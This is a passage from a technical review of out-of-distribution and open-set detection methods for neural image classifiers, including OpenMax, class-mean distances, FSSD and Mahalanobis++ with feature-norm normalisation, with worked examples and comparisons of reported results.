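A single threshold also assumes that all classes are equally spread out. Suppose the training inputs of class A lie within a distance of 2 from their mean, and those of class B within 6 of theirs. A threshold of 5 accepts an input at distance 4.5 from A's mean, more than twice as far as any known member of A, and rejects some members of B. Bendale and Boult found that classes differ in this way, and designed OpenMax, a replacement for softmax, to model the distances of each class separately.

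The setup for class k has three steps:

1. Average the activation vectors of the training inputs that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance of each of these inputs from the mean.
3. Take the 20 largest distances and fit a Weibull distribution to them.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. The fit gives a curve that turns a distance d into a number between 0 and 1:

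Fₖ(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − tₖ)/λₖ)^κₖ)

Here tₖ is the distance at which the curve starts to rise from 0, λₖ sets how slowly it rises, and κₖ sets its shape. A value near 0 means the distance is ordinary for class k, and a value near 1 means the input is farther out than nearly all of the most distant known members.

OpenMax then processes a new input as follows:

1. Rank the classes by logit and take the top ten.
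2. For the class at rank i, compute the weight ωₖ = 1 − ((10 − i)/10) × Fₖ(dₖ), where dₖ is the distance from that class's mean.
3. Multiply each of the ten logits by its weight.
4. Add up everything that step 3 removed, Σ ℓₖ(1 − ωₖ). This is the score for "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to the revised logits and the unknown score together.
6. Reject the input if "unknown" has the highest probability, or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

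(The algorithm as printed has the exponential where Fₖ stands in step 2. Taken literally, that would cut the scores of typical inputs and leave those of distant ones alone. Bendale and Boult's own description, which bases the rejection on the Weibull curve, fits the version given here.)

A toy network with ten classes shows what distance from the class mean adds to softmax. One class is the hammerhead shark, whose mean logits are 8 for hammerhead, 4 for great white shark and 0 for everything else. A familiar image matches this mean exactly. An unfamiliar image also scores 8 for hammerhead, but its 4 is for baseball. Softmax gives both images a 98% probability of being a hammerhead, because that probability doesn't depend on which other class has the 4.

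The unfamiliar image is 5.7 from the hammerhead mean. Suppose F is 0.95 at this distance, and each image is far enough from the mean of its second-ranked class that F is 1 there.

| | Hammerhead | Great white | Baseball | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar image, logits | 8 | 4 | 0 | – |
| Familiar image, revised | 8 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Unfamiliar image, logits | 8 | 0 | 4 | – |
| Unfamiliar image, revised | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

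The familiar image now gets a 99% probability of being a hammerhead, and the unfamiliar image gets a probability of more than 99.9% of being "unknown".

Real networks show such patterns. In the network Bendale and Boult used, an image of a hammerhead shark also raised the logits of other sharks, whales and large fish, but not those of dogs or baseballs. They tested OpenMax on "fooling" images, which people cannot recognise but which a network labels with near certainty. Making such an image raises the score of one class without adjusting the scores of related classes, so the overall pattern ends up far from the class mean.

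The test used AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier that labels about 57% of the validation images correctly. The 80,000 test images comprised 50,000 from known classes, 15,000 photographs from 360 categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped, and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection. OpenMax was particularly good at rejecting the fooling images, so these totals may overstate its advantage on photographs of new classes.

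Scoring by distance from the class means has clear limits with photographs. A new kind of shark can produce almost the same pattern as a known one, only weaker, and still be close to the known mean. OpenMax therefore also keeps a threshold on the probability. OpenMax also often rejected images of known classes that contained several objects. In one example, it rejected a picture of an agama (a lizard) with a jeep, but accepted both when Bendale and Boult cropped the picture around each one separately.

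Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax, unlike softmax, accepts only a limited region around the class means. That region is in the space of activation vectors, so the network could still map an unfamiliar image into it.

### Does the extra machinery help?

*Deep Open Set Identification for RF Devices* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compares OpenMax with a fixed distance threshold. The researchers recorded voice signals from six radio transmitters of a similar type, trained a network on some of the transmitters and tested whether it could reject the others. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent.

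| Method | 1 unseen device | 2 unseen | 3 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 81.3 | 80.0 | 64.2 |
| OpenMax | 94.2 | 94.9 | 93.4 |

The fixed threshold did badly even though Wang, Liu and colleagues reported its best result over a range of thresholds. But OpenMax also uses a separate curve for each class and the network's own scores, so the result doesn't show that the Weibull fit in particular makes the difference. OpenMax's accuracy fell to 82% on these signals when the unseen devices outnumbered the known ones.

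Jia and Chan's results were less one-sided. They compared OpenMax with the nearest-class-mean procedure, using networks trained with ordinary cross-entropy on six classes of each dataset. They report both AUROC and the F1 score, which is high for a class only if the system finds most of the class's members and is usually right when it names the class. The F1 scores below are averages over the known classes and the unknown class.

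| Dataset | AUROC, nearest mean | AUROC, OpenMax | F1, nearest mean | F1, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.926 | 0.914 | 0.759 | 0.881 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.580 | 0.676 | 0.539 | 0.631 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.915 | 0.874 | 0.856 | 0.868 |
| Android malware | 0.751 | 0.415 | 0.459 | 0.306 |

The nearest mean had the higher AUROC on three of the four datasets, but OpenMax had the higher F1 score on three. AUROC depends only on how a method orders the inputs, whereas F1 also depends on the threshold and the labels. On the Android samples, the nearest mean had a respectable AUROC, while OpenMax's was worse than guessing. But the nearest mean's F1 score for the unknown class was only 0.003, so its threshold let almost every unknown sample through.

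A per-class model of distance seems to help more with turning distances into decisions than with improving the distances themselves. The model also needs tuning, and Bendale and Boult chose its settings using some images from outside the known classes. They found that fitting it to more than 20 distances per class made it reject more unfamiliar images, but also too many known ones.

### Logits or hidden features

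OpenMax computes its class means from the logits, which Bendale and Boult call the "penultimate" layer because they count softmax as the last. The name has caused some confusion. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024) takes the class means from the last hidden layer, one step before the logits, and describes the original OpenMax as doing the same. This version measures distances in the hidden layer but still applies the weights to the logits.

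The choice matters because the logits discard information. If W is the matrix of output weights, and both averages use the same inputs, the difference between an input's logits and the mean logits of class k is

W(z − μₖ)

Distance measured in the logits leaves out any part of z − μₖ that the output weights ignore. Suppose a network's logits for two classes depend only on the first two of its three features. An input at (7, 0, 9) is then 8 away from a class mean at (7, 0, 1) in the hidden layer, but the distance between their logits is zero. With six classes and 128 features, the output weights ignore at least 122 independent directions.

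A distance between logits can't detect an unfamiliar input that differs from familiar ones only in hidden-layer directions that don't affect the logits. But those directions also contain variation unrelated to the classes, which can make distances in the hidden layer noisier. Bendale and Boult tested only the logits, and Wang, Liu and colleagues tested only a hidden ReLU layer, so neither experiment shows whether the logits or the hidden layer works better.

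The type of distance can also matter. Bendale and Boult combined the Euclidean distance with the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, and found that either one alone did only marginally worse. In a test by Wang, Liu and colleagues with three unseen devices, the combination rejected 93% of the signals from those devices, the Euclidean distance 89% and the cosine distance 44%. The cosine distance may have done poorly because their hidden layer had only one unit per known device, and the direction of a vector with three features can't reveal much beyond which device it resembles.

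Some later methods nevertheless compare only directions. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes *CTM* as scoring an input by its highest cosine similarity to any class mean. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) rescales the class means to length 1 and uses means from several layers.

### The mean of an unknown class

In an experiment, researchers can compute the mean of the inputs they held out as unknown, as well as the means of the known classes, to see where an unknown class ends up. Jia and Chan did this for MNIST with a network trained with plain cross-entropy. The known digits were 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9, and the remaining digits, 1, 5, 7 and 8, formed a single unknown class. The activation vectors came from a layer of six units just before the softmax layer.

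The mean for every known digit had at least one large feature, with a magnitude between 1.2 and 1.8, while the mean for the unknown class had only relatively small features. Jia and Chan attribute this to the network never having learned the unknown class's features, because that class was absent from training. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis.

Jia and Chan then squared the difference between each feature of a known mean and the same feature of the unknown mean. These squared differences add up to the squared distance between the two means. They were larger for larger known features, and they grew faster as the known feature increased. If the unknown feature is 0, raising a known feature from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.05 to the squared distance, but raising it from 1.8 to 1.9 adds 0.37.

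The faster growth comes from squaring, so it would appear with any small unknown mean and isn't separate evidence about the network. Jia and Chan designed MMF because of this growth. MMF is a term added to the training loss to enlarge the largest features of the known classes.

### How size and distance are connected

The same expansion as before, applied to a known mean μₖ and an unknown mean μᵤ, connects the two signals:

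‖μₖ − μᵤ‖² = ‖μₖ‖² + ‖μᵤ‖² − 2 μₖ · μᵤ

The squared distance between the known and unknown means is the sum over features of (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab, where a is the known mean's value for a feature and b is the unknown mean's. If the unknown mean is close to the origin, the last two terms are small, and the distance between the means is roughly the norm of the known mean.

If the known mean is (3, 0, 0) and the unknown mean is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the squared distance between them is 9 + 0.75 − 3 = 6.75, so they are 2.60 apart. The distance depends on their dot product as well as their lengths. If the unknown mean kept its length but pointed in the same direction as the known mean, they would be only 2.13 apart.

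Longer activation vectors make unknown classes easier to reject only if the gap between classes grows faster than the spread within them. If the network simply doubles all its activation vectors, the distance between the two class means doubles to 5.20, but the spread within each class doubles too. Known inputs that were up to 2 away from their mean are now up to 4 away. Because every distance has doubled, the order of the outlier scores stays the same and the AUROC doesn't change.

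The expansion also applies to a single input. If the input's feature vector z is very short, its distance from the mean of class k is about ‖μₖ‖, and at least ‖μₖ‖ − ‖z‖. In this report's first toy network, the class means (7, 0, 1) and (0, 8, 1) have norms of 7.1 and 8.1, and the distance threshold is 5. Any feature vector with a norm below 2 is therefore too far from both means, and the distance rule rejects the input without a separate test of size.

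### Why a small mean can mislead

A small class mean does not imply that the individual vectors are small. The vectors (4, 0) and (−4, 0) each have a norm of 4, but they average to (0, 0). In general, for the N inputs of a class with mean μ,

(1/N) Σ ‖z‖² = ‖μ‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖z − μ‖²

The average squared norm of a set of vectors equals the squared norm of their mean plus their average squared distance from that mean. A mean near the origin can therefore come from short vectors, or from long vectors that point in different directions.

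This is possible in Jia and Chan's measurement because their unknown class mixes four different digits, and the layer is linear, so its features can be negative as well as positive. If the 1s produce a large positive value in some feature and the 8s a large negative one, the two cancel.

ReLU features are never negative, so they cannot cancel when averaged, but mixing classes still reduces the norm of the mean. Suppose four digits each activate a different unit with a value of 4, and all other features are zero. Each input has a norm of 4, but their mean is (1, 1, 1, 1), which has a norm of 2. Averaging four known digits would have the same effect.

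The small mean of the unknown inputs is consistent with their feature vectors being short, but it doesn't prove that they are. A fairer test would compute a separate mean for each unknown digit or, better, compare the norms of individual feature vectors.

Nobody can compute the mean of an unknown class before deployment, because the class hasn't appeared yet. The distance between a known mean and an unknown mean also describes a pair of classes, not an individual input, so it cannot serve as an input's score. It is useful as a diagnostic, for instance to see how a change in training affects classes that a researcher has held out.

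### Measuring from where unfamiliar inputs gather

Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, looked for a reference point on the unfamiliar side that is available in advance. They observed that in a trained network the activation vectors of unfamiliar inputs tend to gather around one point, F\*, which they call the feature space singularity. Their score is the distance from it:

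FSSD(x) = ‖z − F\*‖

Unlike a small distance from a class mean, a small distance from F\* indicates that an input is unfamiliar. If F\* were the origin, this distance would equal the feature norm.

Their explanation starts from the random weights that a network has before training. At that stage almost all inputs, familiar or not, produce similar activation vectors. Training then changes the weights so as to move the vectors of the training inputs, and the same changes also move the vector of any other input x, at the rate

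dz(x)/dt = −Σₘ Θ(x, xₘ) gₘ

The sum runs over the training inputs xₘ. The vector gₘ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of xₘ, and Θ(x, xₘ) measures how similarly the features of x and xₘ respond to a small change in the weights. If x has little in common with any training input, Θ(x, xₘ) is small for every xₘ, and the feature vector of x stays near its starting point. In a small network that learned MNIST digits, the feature vectors of digits quickly moved away from their starting points, while those of clothing pictures stayed close to theirs.

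Unlike the cross-entropy argument for long vectors, this argument explains why training should not move the vectors of unfamiliar inputs along with those of familiar ones. But the explanation weakens the more the unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. An unfamiliar handwritten 7, for example, shares strokes with the digits the network has learned, so training would move its vector too.

To estimate F\*, Huang and colleagues feed the trained network images of uniform random noise and average the resulting activation vectors. Noise needs no knowledge of the known classes or of the unfamiliar ones. Where noise makes no sense as an input, they use the average of some unfamiliar validation data instead. The full method has four steps:

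1. Estimate F\* separately for each layer.
2. Change every pixel of the test image slightly, in the direction that increases its distance from F\*. Familiar images tend to react more strongly to this.
3. Measure the new distance in each layer.
4. Add up the distances, with a weight for each layer.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent for some of their tests.

| Known and unfamiliar inputs | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis | FSSD |
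|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and MNIST digits | 77.3 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 89.9 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet dogs and other ImageNet images | 88.5 | 83.3 | 93.1 |
| Web photos of celebrities and video stills | 60.0 | 82.5 | 86.7 |
| Bacterial genomes, older and newer | 69.6 | 70.4 | 74.8 |

Huang and colleagues chose the layer weights and the size of the pixel changes on 1,000 validation images from each pair of datasets, including the unfamiliar one, so they tuned the method on the same kind of input it later had to reject. The Mahalanobis distance was tuned with the same advantage, so the comparison between those two columns is fair, but both could do worse on kinds of input that weren't used for tuning.

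The score also varies with image quality. In a network for recognising faces, images close to F\* were not faces, those somewhat farther away were poor pictures of faces, and the farthest were good pictures of faces. Rejecting poor pictures may be useful, but it is a different task from rejecting new classes.

Noise may be a poor guide to F\* in the newer networks that Müller and Hein measured. In those networks, noise tends to have short feature vectors and unfamiliar photographs tend to have long ones, so the two don't gather in one place, and a photograph could be far from the point found using noise.

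### Checking the distance against the logits

Class means can also be used to check the classifier's prediction. In *Improving Wildlife Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on features from existing networks to recognise five African animals (buffalo, elephant, lion, leopard and rhino). Their rule accepts an image only if the nearest class mean is that of the animal the classifier predicts, so it needs no threshold. The unfamiliar images showed six other species, including cheetahs and hippos.

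With the best set of features, this rule had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.74 for the top softmax probability. One likely reason is that the nearest mean and the classifier rely on the same features. If the network produces similar features for a cheetah and a leopard, both methods will label the cheetah "leopard", so their agreement doesn't show that the label is correct.

Replacing the yes-or-no rule with a graded score raised the AUROC to 0.80 with features from general ImageNet training. The choice of features mattered at least as much, since the graded score's AUROC was only between 0.53 and 0.65 with features from three networks trained on animals or other living things.

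Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, tested a graded score on a larger scale. They used frozen features from BioCLIP-2, a network trained on images of living things, and added a small classifier. The score compares two sets of class probabilities. One set, p, is the ordinary softmax of the logits. The other, q, comes from the distances dₖ to the class means, as the softmax of 1/dₖ, so that nearer classes get higher probabilities. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.) The agreement between them is

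(1 − JS(p, q)) × (1 − H(q)/log₂ n) × (1 − H(p)/log₂ n)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if p and q are identical and grows the more they differ. H is the entropy, which is highest when a set of probabilities is spread evenly over the n classes. An input therefore gets a high score only if both sets clearly favour the same class.

Using 1/dₖ makes the score depend on the scale of the features. With two classes at distances 0.5 and 1, q is 73% and 27%. Doubling all the activation vectors makes the distances 1 and 2, and q becomes 62% and 38%, although the input is no less typical of its class. If all the distances are much larger than 1, q is almost even for every input. The divergence is then nearly the same whichever class the classifier predicts, so it no longer measures whether the prediction agrees with the distances.

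One classifier learned ten groups of African animals and another learned eighteen groups of Swedish ones. Both then had to reject other, mostly African species, such as zebras, giraffes and baboons. These are the AUROCs in per cent for five of the nine methods in the comparison:

| Method | African | Swedish |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | 93.4 | 95.4 |
| Top softmax probability | 93.1 | 91.2 |
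| ViM | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| PostMax | 94.2 | 80.6 |
| NNGuide | 92.9 | 97.8 |

(The abstract and the table of results give 95.35 for the Swedish animals, but the running text gives 95.08.)

The agreement score came third on the African animals and second on the Swedish ones. Huo and colleagues say it isn't the best on either dataset but claim it is the most consistent across both. It is more consistent than PostMax, which adjusts the logits by the feature norm, and NNGuide, which uses distances to individual training images. But it is less consistent than ViM, which combines the logits with the part of the feature vector outside the main directions of the training data. ViM's two results are closer together, and its lower result is slightly higher than the agreement score's lower result.

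The agreement score had an FPR95 of 15% on the African animals and 17% on the Swedish ones, compared with 19% and 29% for the top softmax probability. Huo and colleagues don't report results for the distance to the nearest class mean alone, so it is unclear how much of this improvement comes from the class means and how much from combining several measures of confidence.

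## Correcting distance scores for feature size

Doubling all of a network's activation vectors would double every Euclidean distance to a class mean. It would not change the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class mean relative to how much known inputs vary. But the Mahalanobis distance still depends on the norm of each input's activation vector. In many recent image classifiers, an input with a short enough activation vector gets a good Mahalanobis score whatever the picture shows.

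### The Mahalanobis score

The Euclidean distance treats a difference of 1 the same way in every feature. But some features vary widely among pictures of the same class, so that a difference of 1 is ordinary, while others hardly vary at all. Features can also vary together. The Mahalanobis score takes both facts into account with a covariance matrix S, which it estimates from the training inputs along with the class means:

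S = (1/N) Σ (z − μ_y)(z − μ_y)ᵀ, summed over all N training inputs

Here μ_y is the mean of the input's own class. The diagonal of S contains the variance of each feature within classes, and the other entries show how each pair of features varies together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from a new input to the mean of class k is

Dₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

The outlier score is the smallest of these, minₖ Dₖ(z), and the rule rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. (Taking the square root would not change the order of the inputs.)

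Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. An input that is 1 above the class mean in both features has a squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1.1. An input that is 1 above in one feature and 1 below in the other has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 10, although its Euclidean distance is the same.

An equivalent formula uses directions in feature space along which the known inputs vary without any correlation:

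Dₖ(z) = Σᵢ aᵢ² / λᵢ

Here aᵢ is the input's offset from the class mean along direction i, and λᵢ is the variance of known inputs in that direction. A small offset can add a lot to the distance if known inputs barely vary in that direction. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) examined one vision transformer in which the low-variance directions accounted for most of the separation between known and unfamiliar images.

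The score is based on two assumptions: the activation vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and all classes have the same covariance. Using a separate covariance matrix for each class would avoid the second assumption, but with 1,024 features each matrix has more than 500,000 distinct entries, and ImageNet has only somewhat over a thousand training images per class to estimate them from.

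### Norms that vary too much

Müller and Hein wanted to know why the Mahalanobis score works well in some ImageNet classifiers and badly in others that are just as accurate. Their main example was SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features and 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. With a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet pictures, it also accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar photographs in NINCO. Another transformer, ViT-B augreg, accepted only 31.3% of them despite its lower accuracy of 84.5%. ("Augreg" is a training recipe that combines altered copies of the training images with limits on the weights.)

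If classes were Gaussian, the norms within a class would barely vary. The squared norm of an input from class k would average trace(S) + ‖μₖ‖², where trace(S) is the sum of the feature variances. With many features, high values in some would mostly offset low values in others, so each input's squared norm would stay close to this average. For example, if a network had 1,024 uncorrelated features, each with a variance of 1, and class means of norm 20, the average squared norm would be 1,024 + 400 = 1,424. This corresponds to a norm of about 37.7, and 95% of the norms would fall between about 36 and 39.

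To test this expectation, Müller and Hein drew artificial vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B. The norms of these vectors varied little. As in most of the networks they examined, the feature norms of the real training images varied far more, both within and between classes, and some were far from the average.

The assumption that all classes share one covariance also failed. Müller and Hein compared each class's variance with the shared variance along random directions in feature space and averaged the squared relative difference. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half. For ViT-B augreg it was 0.05, a typical difference of about 22%.

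With a shared covariance, the Mahalanobis score is too loose for classes that vary little and too strict for classes that vary a lot, as is a single threshold on the Euclidean distance.

The errors of SwinV2-B are consistent with this. With the usual threshold, the known images that the score wrongly rejected came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. If every image were equally likely to be rejected, a class with 50 test images would have about an 8% chance of having none rejected, so the rejected images would come from about 920 classes.

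### How the zero vector can pass

In SwinV2-B, images with long activation vectors got high outlier scores and images with short ones got low scores, whether or not the images were known. Müller and Hein tested this dependence by multiplying the activation vectors of all the NINCO images by the same factor, which changes their length but not their direction. They left the vectors of the known images unchanged.

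Doubling the norms made the score reject every unfamiliar image, while halving them made it accept every one. The score still accepted them all at smaller factors, including zero, which reduced all their feature vectors to the same vector of zeros.

This seems odd if one thinks of each class as a tight ball around its mean, with the origin somewhere outside. But in a space with many dimensions, typical members of a class are not close to their mean. The training inputs' squared Mahalanobis distances to their own class means average exactly d, the number of features, because

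(1/N) Σ (z − μ_y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_y) = trace(S⁻¹S) = d

This is true for a distribution of any shape. If the distribution is Gaussian, nearly all the distances are also close to that average. With 1,024 features, a typical known input has a squared distance of about 1,024, and a threshold of about 1,100 accepts 95% of known inputs. The known inputs of a class therefore form a thin shell around the mean, with almost nothing inside it. The rule rejects only inputs outside the shell, so it accepts the origin if the origin lies inside the shell.

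In the illustrative network, where each class mean has norm 20, the squared distance from the origin to every class mean is 400, far below the threshold. Now take an unfamiliar input with norm 30 whose vector is at right angles to all the class means, so that its direction suggests no known class. These are its squared distances to the nearest mean after rescaling:

| Factor | Norm | Squared distance | Decision |
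|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 15 | 625 | Accept |
| 1 | 30 | 1,300 | Reject |
| 2 | 60 | 4,000 | Reject |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the one in SwinV2-B.

Large variation in the norms makes it easier for the origin to pass. If the class means had norm 40 instead of 20, the squared distance from the origin would be 1,600, and the rule would reject the origin. If variation in the norms then doubled every variance in S, the squared distance would fall to 800. Known inputs would still average 1,024, so the origin would pass.

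Müller and Hein point out that black or single-coloured pictures can avoid rejection because of this weakness, since their vectors are often short. Natural photographs of unknown classes tend to have longer vectors than known images in these networks, which should help the score reject them. However, many NINCO images still had short enough vectors in SwinV2-B to pass.

### Dividing by the norm

Since the trouble comes from the norm, Müller and Hein remove it. Their method, Mahalanobis++, leaves the network as it is and changes only the vectors that enter the score:

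1. Divide the activation vector of every training input by its own norm, ẑ = z/‖z‖, so that all the vectors have length 1.
2. Compute the class means and the shared covariance matrix from these normalised vectors.
3. Divide the activation vector of each new input by its norm, and compute the Mahalanobis score as before.

Step 2 is essential, because means and covariances from the original vectors would have the wrong scale. In the illustrative network, the unfamiliar input now has a squared distance of about 1,800 at any factor above zero, since the factor cancels in the division. Known inputs still average 1,024, so the rule rejects it. (A vector of exact zeros has no direction, so the division fails and a working system has to handle it separately.)

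In SwinV2-B, normalising also brought the vectors closer to both assumptions. Extreme values became milder, and the measure of how much the classes' variances differ fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The wrongly rejected images came from 728 classes instead of 634, which is fairer but still fewer classes than chance would give.

The table shows the FPR95 in per cent before and after normalising. The five sets of unfamiliar images are NINCO, a second set of hard cases, plants and animals, textures, and general photographs.

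| Networks | Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 44 | All five sets | 42.5 | 34.9 |
| Average of 44 | NINCO | 53.8 | 42.9 |
| SwinV2-B | NINCO | 58.2 | 31.3 |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | NINCO | 34.6 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | All five sets | 95.5 | 44.5 |

After normalising, SwinV2-B matched the figure on NINCO that ViT-B augreg had without it. ConvNeXtV2-L, a large convolutional network, had the lowest FPR95 on NINCO of any network and method in the comparison. A ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss improved the most, from an original score no better than chance. Such a loss usually doesn't depend on feature norms, so the norms may vary for reasons unrelated to the classes.

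Müller and Hein also ran 17 noise tests on each network, using simple synthetic images, and counted a test as failed if the score accepted at least 10% of the images as familiar. With the original Mahalanobis score, a ConvNeXtV2 network failed 5 tests, a SwinV2 network failed 10, and a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer failed 14. With normalised features, none of the three networks failed any test.

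The covariance matrix is still useful after the norm is removed. Comparing directions by cosine similarity is a simpler way to ignore the norm, and it gave SwinV2-B an FPR95 of 45.9% on NINCO, compared with 31.3% for Mahalanobis++. Müller and Hein compared four such direction-based methods with Mahalanobis++ on NINCO, and at least one of the four did better on only two of the 44 networks.

An older correction, the relative Mahalanobis distance, keeps the norm but fits one more Gaussian to all the training inputs, regardless of class. The score is an input's squared distance to the nearest class minus its squared distance to this overall Gaussian, which measures how much better the class fits the input than the training data in general does. On NINCO, this lowered the average FPR95 from 53.8% to 49.2%. With normalised vectors, the relative distance reached 43.2%, about the same as Mahalanobis++,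 so the subtraction added little once the norm was removed.

Normalising also helped on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%, about the same drop as on ImageNet.

### Networks that lose from normalising

Normalising improved the average over the five sets for 41 of the 44 networks. These are the three exceptions, with FPR95 in per cent:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
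|---|---|---|
| ViT-B augreg | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ViT-L augreg | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5 | 52.0 |

The two augreg transformers already met the assumptions fairly well. Their norms varied little, had few extreme values, and were unrelated to the Mahalanobis score. Dividing by the norm corrected nothing (the measure of unequal variances stayed at 0.05 for ViT-B augreg), but it removed whatever information the norms contained, which may be why the results got slightly worse.

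These properties come from the details of training rather than from the type of network. The model augreg2 has the same design as ViT-B augreg and started from the same pretrained weights, but its final training used a different learning rate and different alterations of the images. It classified ImageNet slightly more accurately, yet its norms varied widely and its average FPR95 was 54.2%. Normalising reduced this to 38.2%, still well above the 25.7% of ViT-B augreg. Normalising can therefore help, but it does not make all feature spaces equally good for the score.

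Normalising worsened ResNet-50's overall average for a different reason. It lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 65.4% on the two sets of near unfamiliar images but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on the three far sets. The larger ResNet-101 had the same split, though its overall average still improved. Perhaps the feature norms in these networks helped to separate far images from known ones, and normalising removed that information.

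### Removing only part of the norm

Janiak and colleagues replace the choice between keeping and discarding the norm with a sliding scale. They divide each activation vector by a power of its norm:

φ(z) = z / ‖z‖^β

Dividing each feature vector z by ‖z‖^β keeps its direction and changes its norm to ‖z‖^(1−β). The method then fits the means and covariance to the transformed vectors and computes the ordinary Mahalanobis score. Setting β to 0 gives the original score, and setting it to 1 gives Mahalanobis++.

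Suppose two inputs have norms of 4 and 100, a ratio of 25. With β = 0.5, the norms become 2 and 10, and the ratio falls to 5. With β = 1, both norms become 1. A negative β increases the ratio. For example, β = −1 gives norms of 16 and 10,000. A β above 1 reverses the order, so β = 2 gives 0.25 and 0.01.

When Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2, the best one varied widely between networks and between sets of unfamiliar images. It was sometimes negative, which means emphasising the norm helped in those cases. But finding the best value this way requires the unfamiliar images, which aren't available before deployment. Their selection rule uses only known images and combines two measurements.

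The first measurement is the local dimension, m, which estimates in how many directions the known vectors spread out around a typical input. For each input it uses the distances r₁ to r₅₀ to its 50 nearest neighbours:

m = −1 / (average of log(rⱼ / r₅₀))

If a typical neighbour is half as far away as the 50th, m is about 1.4. If it is 95% as far away, m is about 20. In a space with many dimensions, most of a ball's volume is near its surface, so most neighbours are nearly as far away as the 50th.

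The other measurement, s, describes how unevenly variation within classes is spread across directions. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances λᵢ, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep line means that a few directions contain most of the variation.

The rule then works as follows:

1. Transform the held-out known vectors with each candidate β from −2 to 2.
2. For each β, compute the product P(β) = m × |s|.
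3. Average the values of P at the two ends of the range.
4. Choose the β, other than the two ends, whose P differs most from that average.

The rule selects the β at the turning point of P, which is the peak if P mostly rises and then falls, or the bottom if it falls and then rises. If there is no clear turning point, the rule selects the β with the highest P.

When β = 0, networks with a lower product tend to have better detection, but within a single network the rule usually selects the highest product. Janiak and colleagues correctly say that the two relationships need not agree, but this still leaves the rule with more support from its results than from theory. The choice also depends partly on where the search range ends.

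Their explanation is based on how much the scores of known inputs vary, which they approximate with a formula that uses the local dimension and the slope and straightness of the fitted line. Even with coefficients fitted separately for each network, the formula's median rank correlation with the actual variation was only 0.54, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The results were still good. The table shows the average FPR95, in per cent, over five sets of unfamiliar images for all twelve networks compared and for three of them.

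| Networks | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| ViT, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 35.7 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| ViT-L, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 25.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
| CLIP, pretrained on a larger ImageNet | 33.5 | 27.8 | 26.4 |

The chosen β did better than full normalising in nine of the twelve networks, but by a wide margin in only a few. The two ViT networks, where full normalising made results worse, account for over 70% of the average gain. The rule is therefore useful mainly for identifying such networks without any unfamiliar images. For most of the others, dividing by the norm is nearly as good.

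### Distances to the other classes

Mahalanobis++ uses only the distance to the nearest class mean. Kim and Yoon (2026) found in *MahaVar* that the distances to the other class means are also useful. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a known image was typically close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others. An unfamiliar image was fairly far from all of them, and its nearest mean stood out less. The distances of a known image therefore had a higher variance across the classes.

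MahaVar keeps the normalised vectors and subtracts this variance from the usual outlier score, with a weight α:

score = minₖ Dₖ(ẑ) − α × Varₖ[Dₖ(ẑ)]

Suppose a known input has squared distances of 4, 10, 10 and 10 to four class means, and an unfamiliar one has 4, 6, 6 and 6. The nearest mean is equally far from both, so Mahalanobis++ cannot separate them. The variances of their squared distances are 6.75 and 0.75. With α = 0.5, the known input gets an outlier score of about 0.6 and the unfamiliar one about 3.6.

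Kim and Yoon attribute the pattern to neural collapse, a tendency of long-trained classifiers to pull the vectors of each class towards its mean and to space the means evenly. In the ideal case, the C class means are all a distance K apart, and a known input lies exactly on the mean of its class. Its squared Euclidean distance is then 0 to that mean and K² to each of the others, so the variance of the squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C².

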